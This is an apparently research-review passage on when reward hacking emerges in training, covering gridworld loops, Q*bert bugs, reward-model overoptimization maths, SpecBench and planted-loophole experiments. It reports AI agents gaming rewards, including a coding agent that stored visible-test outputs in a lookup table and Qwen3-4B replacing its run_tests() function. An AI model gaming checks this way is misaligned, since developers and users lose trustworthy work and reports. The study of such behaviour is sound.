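*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a simplified version of CoastRunners. The track is a ring of eight cells around a central wall. Four of the cells have arrows that point clockwise, and the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters one in the direction of the arrow. It loses 1 point for every move. A separate score, hidden from the agent, is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves.

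The agent can cheat by stepping on and off the same arrow cell. If it starts from a corner, this loop gives rewards of +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, the same sequence it would get by driving around the track. The two strategies therefore earn the same return under any discount factor, and each earns 50 points in a 100-step episode. In CoastRunners, by contrast, circling earned more than racing. But the loop is easier to learn than driving around the track, because the agent has to choose the right move in only two cells instead of eight, and every success reinforces the same two choices.

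*AI Safety Gridworlds* reports that after one million steps, or 10,000 episodes, two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, had both learned to move back and forth on the track instead of completing laps. It would be hard to tell from Rainbow's behaviour during training when it learned this loop, because the researchers made all its moves random at first and reduced the random share to 1% over 900,000 steps. Halfway through, about half of its moves were still random, which would have kept interrupting any loop. The behaviour could therefore look late even if the agent had learned early that it earned reward.

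*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained only on the points find the exploit on their own. To get well-behaved agents, the researchers trained ten on the hidden score for 500,000 steps, and all ten learned to drive laps. They then changed each network's weights in small steps that kept the points almost constant but made its behaviour as different as possible. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a single arrow.

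An agent that already races properly can thus move to the loop without losing reward. A late discovery in CoastRunners would have required the same order, proper racing first and the loop second, but here the researchers used a search method designed to find different behaviour. Ordinary training would not have favoured the switch, since the loop earns no more than the laps.

### Language models on the same track

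In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of the track to language models that had not been trained on it. The prompt contained the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the reward. Each episode lasted 50 moves, in which perfect laps or a perfect loop would earn the same 25 points. They also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, using the points as the reward.

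| Agent | Points | Net clockwise moves |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect loop | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the task | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the task | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no training on the task | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, no training on the task | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion parameters, after training | About 22 | Near 0 |

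In one episode, GPT-5-mini moved around for 36 steps and then went back and forth between two cells until the end, even though it had written in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Its average of 12.7 net moves, about a lap and a half, suggests a mixture of behaviours. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned so few points that they can hardly have exploited the reward successfully.

The Qwen2.5 models scored poorly before training and showed no sign of the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao write that the models discovered the loop "immediately" during training and never tried completing laps. The researchers blame a lack of exploration, since a model that can already head for the nearest reward has little reason to look further. The loop and the laps earned equal points, which helps explain why more training did not lead the models to switch. A small bonus for varied choices made no difference,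 and a larger one made training unstable.

Other models did not start with the exploit. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash drove correct laps by default, earning 10 points and making 20 clockwise moves. Gallego then had each model revise its own instructions between rounds, based only on the points it had earned. By the third round, Claude's median result had fallen to −5 points and 10 net moves in the wrong direction. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but Claude had not found an exploit that raised its score.

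One model therefore used the same loophole before any training on the task, others started using it as soon as training began, and some never used it. The flaw alone does not determine when an exploit appears.

### How the Q*bert experiment worked

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colours to complete a level while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used it as one of eight Atari games on which to test canonical evolution strategies, a simple method from the 1970s. The method starts with a neural network that has about 1.7 million random weights, θ, and repeats four steps:

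1. Make 798 copies of the network and add a different random change ε to the weights of each.
2. Let each copy play one episode.
3. Rank the copies by score and select the best 50.
4. Move the original network towards those 50, giving more influence to the higher-ranked ones.

The last step follows the rule

θ_new = θ + σ · (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

where σ sets the size of the random changes and the weight wᵢ of the copy in place i is proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(i). The best copy gets 8.2% of the total weight and the fiftieth gets 0.02%. Since only the rank matters, a copy that scores a million points has no more influence than one that wins by ten points. The evolved creatures described earlier could pass a lucky design on whole, but here the network takes up only a small part of the winner's change. A newly found exploit could easily disappear again unless several copies succeeded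 with similar changes.

The researchers ran the method three times on each game, using 400 processors for 10 hours. They label these results "5 hours" because 800 processors would have taken half as long. The "1 hour" results come from networks saved after 2 hours on the 400 processors, or after one billion frames of play if that came sooner. A run could include thousands of updates, and each thousand took 798,000 episodes.

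The researchers did not end an episode when the agent lost a life, because they wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. They also left large rewards at full size, whereas many reinforcement learning experiments cap them. Both choices gave the agents more opportunity to find unusual ways of scoring.

### Baiting an enemy and making the platforms blink

One Q*bert agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it could keep repeating the trick. The game worked as its rules specified, but those rules let the agent score points without completing levels.

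The other exploit relied on a real bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms in what looked like a random pattern. The game failed to advance to the next round, the platforms began to blink, and the agent quickly gained close to a million points before the time limit. The researchers did not know why this happened. The agent had to complete a level before it could trigger the bug, while the boat loop may not have had such a prerequisite.

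Agents also die deliberately in the game Road Runner. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that dies at a precise moment so that it can replay part of Level 1, where it scores more than on Level 2. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and an agent that mastered it should no longer benefit from the trick. An exploit of this kind could appear partway through training and disappear later, so a researcher who examined only the final agent would miss it.

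### From one hour to five

Chrabaszcz and colleagues evaluated each saved network over 30 episodes. For comparison, they also ran their own version of an evolution strategy from OpenAI, which uses the ranked scores of the whole population to estimate a gradient. The average Q*bert scores were:

| Position after sorting by score | Canonical, 1 hour | Canonical, 5 hours | OpenAI's method, 1 hour | OpenAI's method, 5 hours |
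|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 8,000 | 263,242 | 8,275 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Lowest | 5,850 | 5,137 | 1,250 | 4,300 |

The researchers sorted the scores separately in each column, so a row does not follow a single run. The run that averaged 263,242 at the end could have been the best, middle or worst of the three after one hour. The lowest canonical average fell from 5,850 to 5,137, so at least one run had a lower average at the end than after one hour. However, the 30 scores behind the later figure had a standard deviation of 4,094, so the drop could be due to chance.

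The average of 263,242 has an even larger standard deviation, 433,050. This wide spread fits the description of the blinking-platform bug, which the network exploited in 8 of its 30 evaluation episodes. If all the successes earned one score and all the failures another, the average and standard deviation imply about 970,000 points for a success and a few thousand for a failure. In most episodes, this network probably scored less than the best network had after one hour.

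The one-hour networks showed no sign of the bug. Each of the three canonical networks earned exactly the same score in all 30 of its evaluation episodes, and none scored more than 8,000. Thirty episodes without the bug are still consistent with a rate of up to about 10%, and a noisy copy may have triggered it earlier without affecting the network for long. But no saved network was triggering the bug regularly yet.

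This is better evidence of a late exploit than anything known about CoastRunners, since a study that stopped at one hour would have reported ordinary scores. But the network could have learned to trigger the bug at any point between the one-hour mark and the end. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found that scores often stayed level for long periods, so a flat curve at one hour would not have shown that the search was over.

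### Luck between runs and between episodes

Only one of the three canonical runs reached scores near a million, even though all three used the same settings. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the chance that a five-hour run finds the bug is about 1% to 91%. More training gave each run more opportunities to find the bug but did not guarantee that it would.

For the same reason, the results do not show that OpenAI's method is less likely to find the bug. Its best network scored 12,775 in every evaluation episode, so none of them was a million-point game. But if each run had a one-in-three chance of finding the bug under either method, all three runs would miss it 30% of the time.

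Even the network that had learned the exploit could not use it reliably. The evaluation episodes used the same weights but began with a random delay of up to 30 steps in which the agent did nothing. Small differences at the start apparently determined whether the later sequence of jumps worked. The one-hour networks' scores did not change under the same delays.

An exploit this unreliable is also hard for training to reinforce. Each noisy copy played only one episode, so a copy that could trigger the bug 8 times out of 30 would have had a 73% chance of not triggering it, and selection would then have treated it like any other copy. The researchers tested the current network in two episodes at each update to draw their learning curves, and both tests would have missed the exploit 54% of the time. They would have needed ten episodes per update for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

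## Do longer training and wider search increase exploitation when each is varied on purpose?

Longer training and wider search usually both increase exploitation when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences. As researchers train a policy for longer against such a model, or pick the best of more samples, the quality of its answers tends to rise and then fall. This pattern may not hold for discrete bugs, like the one that made the platforms blink in Q*bert. Few of these experiments contained such a bug, and there is reason to think that longer training and wider search have different effects on whether one is found.

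### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They took four simulations (highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid) and wrote nine proxy rewards, each somewhat different from a true reward. They trained agents on the proxy, scored them on the true reward and varied their optimisation power. They define this as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which depends on its model size, training steps, action precision and observation quality.

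True reward fell in five of the nine pairs as the agents became more powerful, and in four of these it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge from a ramp, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

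Most of this evidence comes from varying the size of the network. Pan and colleagues varied training steps in only one test, on Riverraid. The true reward was for surviving as long as possible while flying smoothly, and the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly. The two rewards rose together at first, then the true reward fell as the proxy kept improving. The true reward did not fall this way when the researchers varied model size instead, using what appears to be the same pair of rewards.

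The agent in that test exploited a badly weighted score, but some Riverraid agents exploited a bug under a different proxy, which rewarded survival with as little shooting as possible. They halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so they survived without having to shoot. Pan and colleagues do not report when in training this began.

### A jump between model sizes is not a jump in time

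In a plot of reward against model size, each point is a separate network that has finished training. The jump in the traffic task means large networks ended up blocking the ramp and small ones didn't. The plot would look the same whether a large network began blocking the ramp in the first hundred updates, drifted towards it over the whole run or switched near the end. A small network might never block the ramp, however long it trains.

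To date the change, the researchers would have had to measure the true reward at regular intervals during one large network's run. Instead, they compared two saved copies of each agent, one from the first 1% of training and one with the highest proxy reward. Across 30 rollouts, the correlation between proxy and true reward was lower for the later copy but usually still high. Two copies are too few to tell whether the correlation fell gradually or all at once. Reward hacking occurred even so, which means a high correlation does not guarantee that a proxy is safe to optimize.

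### Measuring breadth and training on one scale

The simplest way to widen a search is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, so the method isolates the effect of a wider search. A larger training batch widens the search but also makes the updates less noisy. Small-batch runs of hide-and-seek may have stalled because their updates were noisier.

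Researchers compare such methods by how far each one moves the distribution of answers away from the original model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ new(y) · log( new(y) / old(y) )

where old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after optimisation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, the calculation is short. Rank all possible answers by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, so its density is 1. The best of n samples has density n · u^(n−1), which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)) under the new density. Since the average of log u there is −1/n, the result is

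KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats, so widening the search soon takes a lot of compute.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for the KL divergence is only an upper bound. It is accurate when each possible answer is rare and has its own score. It overestimates the divergence when the reward has only a few levels, such as whether a program passes a test. In their example, a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

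This matters for bugs. Suppose an exploit has a baseline rate of 0.1% and earns full marks, while all other answers earn nothing:

| n | KL by the formula | Chosen answers that contain the exploit | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.003 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 3.71 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | Over 99.9% | 6.91 |

The exploit is almost absent at n = 64 and dominant at n = 10,000, and the change is steepest when n is close to one over the baseline rate. The actual KL levels off at 6.91 nats, which is −log 0.001. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same formula for any set of answers. If a user keeps sampling until an answer falls in the set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. An exploit with a baseline rate of one in a million would therefore require a KL divergence of 13.8 nats to appear every time.

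Producing an exploit occasionally requires a much smaller KL divergence than producing it reliably. Suppose the original policy triggers a bug like the one in Q*bert, worth about a million points, in one in a million episodes. A new policy that triggers it in 1% of episodes and otherwise plays as before gains about 10,000 points on average. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.08 nats, less than half that of picking the best of two samples. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't show that a policy is free of exploits.

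### Two curves for a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic comparison of the two routes. A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 90,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm also used in the hide-and-seek experiment.

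With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later damage, and both take different values for the two methods. A little algebra gives the shape of each curve:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at which gold reward peaks | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
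| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL at the second point, relative to the first | 4 times | 7.4 times |

With both longer training and wider search, the true reward therefore rises to a peak and then falls, though it falls more slowly with reinforcement learning. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so they could be optimised against further before the true reward began to fall.

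Distance from the initial policy grows much faster with training steps than with the number of samples in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, the distance d, grew roughly in proportion to training duration. In best-of-n, KL grows only with log n. Doubling d in a training run takes about twice as many steps, but doubling it from its best-of-n value at n = 64 would take about 890,000 samples per prompt.

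That comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of the KL in a training run comes from changes unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and reached a higher peak gold reward. For a learned reward, then, longer training and wider search have broadly similar effects when they raise the proxy score by the same amount.

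Unlike Pan and colleagues, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports no sign that larger policies exploit the proxy more. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Why the average falls smoothly

Random error in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both follow a normal distribution, and we measure both from their averages, then an answer with proxy score x has an expected true reward of

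x · V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where V stands for variance. With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is real. The other half is luck, but more optimisation still helps. A fall requires errors that get worse as answers become more unusual. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and may then keep rewarding length long after it has stopped being useful.

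Such errors differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many prompts gives a smooth curve, but the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. Gao and colleagues show the answers that a small proxy model scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top answer among 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score rose with each increase in the number of samples.

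The average followed a predictable trend. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They caution that the trend may not last, because models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model could cause abrupt changes.

### What newer tests add

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. The rise and fall therefore does not require an explicit reward model.

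A 2026 study looks at how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2qM) ) )

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data and q the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling. If qM is 1,000, that happens at 7.6 nats, or about the best of 5,400 samples.

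They tested how the law depends on the amount of preference data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the peak in gold reward grew in line with √(log M), although log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%, so postponing the peak even modestly takes many more comparisons. Their stand-in for reinforcement learning reweighted the same 8,192 samples without training a model, so it could not produce an answer that the original model had not already written, and it does not test the effect of longer training.

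Under best-of-n, the expected true reward can rise, fall and then rise again as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that rules this out, claiming that the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward is. But suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score are good, those from there to the 99.9th percentile are padded and worthless, and the top 0.1% are good again. If good answers are worth 1 and all others 0, the expected true reward is 0.61 at n = 3, about 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. The paper's experiments with small language models did show the usual rise and collapse, but a developer who stops at the first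 peak cannot assume that it is the highest.

All these studies except the one on direct alignment use a second reward model as the ground truth, and that model might share some of the proxy's mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids that problem by using GSM8K, a set of school math problems with known answers. Accuracy under best-of-n still rose and then fell as n increased.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on duration. It describes training language models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a preference reward model. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Patterns that scored well spread to most answers, and even to the models' reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.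 The paper notes that training can continue much longer with verifiable rewards, such as checks of a final answer. That fits the idea that a learned reward has errors in many places, while a checker may have only a few specific flaws.

### Does any of this apply to bugs?

The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes exploits of surface features that a reward model associates with quality, such as long-winded or flattering answers, from exploits of the environment itself, such as rewriting a test or tampering with a log. A policy can become slightly more long-winded at every update and earn slightly more reward each time, but it either rewrites a test or doesn't. The smooth curves are therefore good evidence about exploits of surface features but poor evidence about when a policy will first find a bug.

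Training changes the policy and best-of-n does not, a difference that matters more when the exploit is a bug. If the starting policy exploits a bug in one of every billion samples, the bug is too rare for any practical best-of-n search to find, but training might make the exploit common if the policy first learns a prerequisite skill.

The cause of an abrupt change during training isn't always clear. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to judge which of two research ideas would work better. At around 23,000 to 24,000 training steps, its answers grew much longer and its reward dropped sharply. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, with no reasoning, and the reward recovered. The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. However, the reward only returned to about its earlier level, so higher reward doesn't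 seem to explain the switch to short answers. Unstable training could have disrupted the model's old behaviour, and it then had no incentive to resume reasoning because short answers received about the same reward.

Planted rewards allow a cleaner comparison. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a run with a fake reward for the word "absolutely". Models that wrote out their reasoning, and so put more effort into each answer, started to exploit the reward sooner than models that answered directly, but both used the word in nearly every answer within 100 steps. The word was easy to produce, though, so neither kind of model had to learn a new skill.

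### Smaller gaps in more capable coding agents

Not all the evidence points towards more exploitation in stronger systems. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and a set of tests that each checked one feature. A hidden set of tests combined the same features, as a real user would. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

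Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps. Even the strongest models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had some gap.

This is a counterexample to the idea that greater capability always makes reward hacking worse, but the gap also includes unintentional failures. An agent that builds each feature of a database separately, and cannot make them work together, will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without deliberately exploiting anything. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that such failures were far more common than deliberate exploits, especially in weaker models. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps mainly because they are better programmers.

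In contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that larger models and models specialised in coding were more vulnerable to hacking. Its models learned from example solutions and then went through reinforcement learning in an environment where they could cheat. On a separate set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. The two results are compatible, since a capable model may have less need to cheat on an ordinary task and still learn to cheat more readily when training rewards it.

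The gap in *SpecBench* also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length is only a rough predictor of the gap, with an R² of 0.21, and longer tasks also had fewer tests for their size. Short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,000 lines of code, and long ones averaged 54 for about 46,000, which is a drop from about ten tests per thousand lines to about one. Longer tasks may therefore have larger gaps because the tests leave more of the program unchecked, rather than because the agents work on them for longer.

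### Effort within one attempt

*SpecBench* tests effort more directly, because its agents revised their programs over many steps. At each step, an agent wrote a new version, ran the visible tests and chose which version to build on. Zhao and colleagues found that more steps did not reliably close the gap. The worst gaps grew in several set-ups, while the typical gap stayed fairly flat in one that always kept the best version so far.

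One attempt at a C compiler shows how extra search can replace a genuine solution with an exploit. At an early step, the agent wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because only the visible score counted. This discrete exploit appeared after a period of legitimate progress, but the paper does not say at which step.

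An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, shows more clearly how reward hacking changes over time. Agents had up to 100 steps to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The researchers counted a case as reward hacking if the program ran faster in an isolated test but did not speed up the training of a full model. The rate rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Some of this increase follows from the definition, because a case can count only once the program runs faster in the isolated test. More steps give more programs time to reach that point, even if the agent has become no more inclined to exploit the test.

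These agents' weights stayed fixed, so anything they discovered persisted only in the code and notes of that attempt, and the chance of an exploit was back at its baseline rate when the next task began. A hundred steps of revision are therefore more like best-of-n or evolutionary search, which select among finished programs, than like a hundred training updates. In a reinforcement learning run, the lookup table's high score would have made the same trick more likely in later attempts at the compiler, and possibly on other tasks.

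## When do language models under reinforcement learning start using a loophole?

In most experiments from 2025 and 2026 that planted a loophole in a language model's training, the model either began to exploit it within 500 updates or had not done so when the run ended. The exploits that did appear came much sooner than those in hide-and-seek, mainly because language models can already write stories, code and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Many exploits therefore occur occasionally from the start, and most of the delay is the time training takes to make them more frequent.

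### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect's keyword experiment shows the timing most clearly, because a story either contains the hidden word or doesn't. The company asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, for stories about an ancient forest. It trained the model for 100 steps with a batch size of 128, and ran a separate experiment for each word.

| Hidden word | Baseline rate | Occurrences in 640 stories | Steps to reach 50% | Average growth of the odds per step |
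|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 | 25% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 | 26% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 | 13% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 | 14% |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 7% |

The occurrences and growth rates are derived from the published figures. The odds of "forgotten" and "midnight" grew at nearly the same rate, as the logarithmic law of amplification predicts, but the odds of the three rarer words grew much more slowly.

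At the measured rate, the first "Tuesday" had a 95% chance of appearing within 15 steps, so the long "search" phase that Prime Intellect proposes for rare words was unlikely here.

This assumes that the baseline rate is accurate. All six rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one. One occurrence is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%. If the true rate was a tenth of the measured one, the average wait for the first "Tuesday" would have been 50 steps, and search could have caused much of the delay. This is less likely for "copper", which appeared twice. Even at the lower limit for two occurrences, about 0.04%, the average wait would be about 20 steps, less than half of the 45 steps that the word took.

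How well the word fits the story may also matter. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, for instance as a copper key, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" made "iron" appear 20 percentage points more often and "seven" 12 points more often. The model apparently had to learn to write a different kind of story, which could have slowed the spread of "Tuesday" even after many rewarded examples.

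In other runs, which rewarded "silver", the word's rate stayed near zero for a while and then climbed to about 50% in roughly 20 steps. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is a twentyfold increase but is barely visible on a chart that goes up to 100%, so it is easy to mistake early growth for a flat phase in which the model is still searching.

### The same word with easier and harder tasks

For the "silver" runs, Prime Intellect asked for short texts that followed several rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The reward was

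(1 − w) · task score + w · hidden score

where the hidden score was 1 if the text contained "silver" and 0 otherwise, and w set its weight. The company kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and changed only how it calculated the task score.

| How the task score worked | Task score during training | Steps until half of texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules or nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
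| Only the easiest rule counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread slowest in the two runs where the honest score was still improving, as the idea of competing gradients predicts. But those two runs were 19 steps apart, nearly as large a gap as the one between the run that averaged over all rules and the all-or-nothing run. With one figure per setting, some of the differences may be due to chance.

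Prompts shifted the onset by a similar amount. Without a system message, "silver" took off at step 64. When a system message told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, it took off at step 41. The company suggests that mentioning metals, even to prohibit them, makes related words more likely. If so, the instruction raised the baseline rate it was meant to lower. The effect was smaller in a model with 3 billion parameters, where "silver" took off at step 66 without the message and step 53 with it.

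### Judges with a planted preference

A hidden keyword is an unusually simple exploit. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B against a language-model judge deliberately biased toward a certain feature. They tried four features on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
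| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Friendly tone | – | None |
| Medical questions | Fixed format | – | None |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones early in training. Features with low ratios, which ordinary training reinforces less, took hold later. But both of the latest onsets involved self-praise, which may have been rare, and an odds ratio does not measure rarity. The researchers suspect that rarity also explains the two settings where no hacking appeared, so their results do not separate the effect of rarity from that of weaker reinforcement.

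They distinguish how easily the model discovers a preference, measured by the onset step, from how fast it exploits the preference afterwards. The onset step is a poor measure of when the model first produces a rewarded example, because about one answer in five has already earned the bonus by then.

After onset, the feature's frequency rose quickly in five of the six runs, by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. In the sixth, the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 hardly affected how fast the features spread.

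Wang and colleagues attribute the slow growth to the difficulty of the format. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format correctly in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. But that gap should reduce the average bonus by only about a third, which seems too little to explain such slow growth. The format may also have conflicted with the users' instructions, so that some answers lost honest points by using it.

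### A test function that the model can replace

Programming environments allow a more serious exploit, because a model can tamper with the test itself. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems. The model could replace the function that tested its code, as in one of Deng and colleagues' environments. The prompt named this function, run_tests(), but did not mention the loophole. An answer earned 3 points if it passed the tests and 0.5 points if the code compiled, so a rigged test earned the same reward as a correct program.

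In an earlier version of the experiment, the untrained model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per step, that is one attempt every four or five steps. The researchers count a run as hacking once exploits outnumber correct answers, which did not happen until about step 80 to 100. Even at the untrained model's rate, the loophole would probably have come up about 20 times by then. By step 200, the model replaced the test function in about 93% of its answers to new problems, including 14% in which it also solved the problem correctly.

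Wong and colleagues report that the model solves about 35% of problems when hacking breaks out, so the exploit must have reached a similar share by then. Going from 0.09% to 35% multiplies the odds of the exploit by about 600. Over 90 steps, this means the odds doubled roughly every ten steps, growing by an average of 7% per step. "Tuesday" spread at the same pace, although the two experiments used different models and learning rates.

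The researchers also compared their usual all-or-nothing reward with one that gave partial credit for each test passed. Hacking broke out slightly later with partial credit, though the difference was not statistically significant. The first exploit came no later, but the gap between it and the outbreak was longer. Partial credit raised the average reward, so the first 50 exploits exceeded the average by less and training reinforced them less. Few other studies separate the discovery of exploits from their amplification this directly.

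An exploit that the model can adopt gradually may not have such a quiet period. In another environment from Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies, and the reward gave extra weight to the number of facts. The model learned to invent dates and names much earlier than it learned to replace the test function, so the researchers ended the biography runs after 200 steps instead of 400. Each extra doubtful date brings a little more reward straight away, whereas a half-written test function may bring none.

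### When 400 more steps changed nothing

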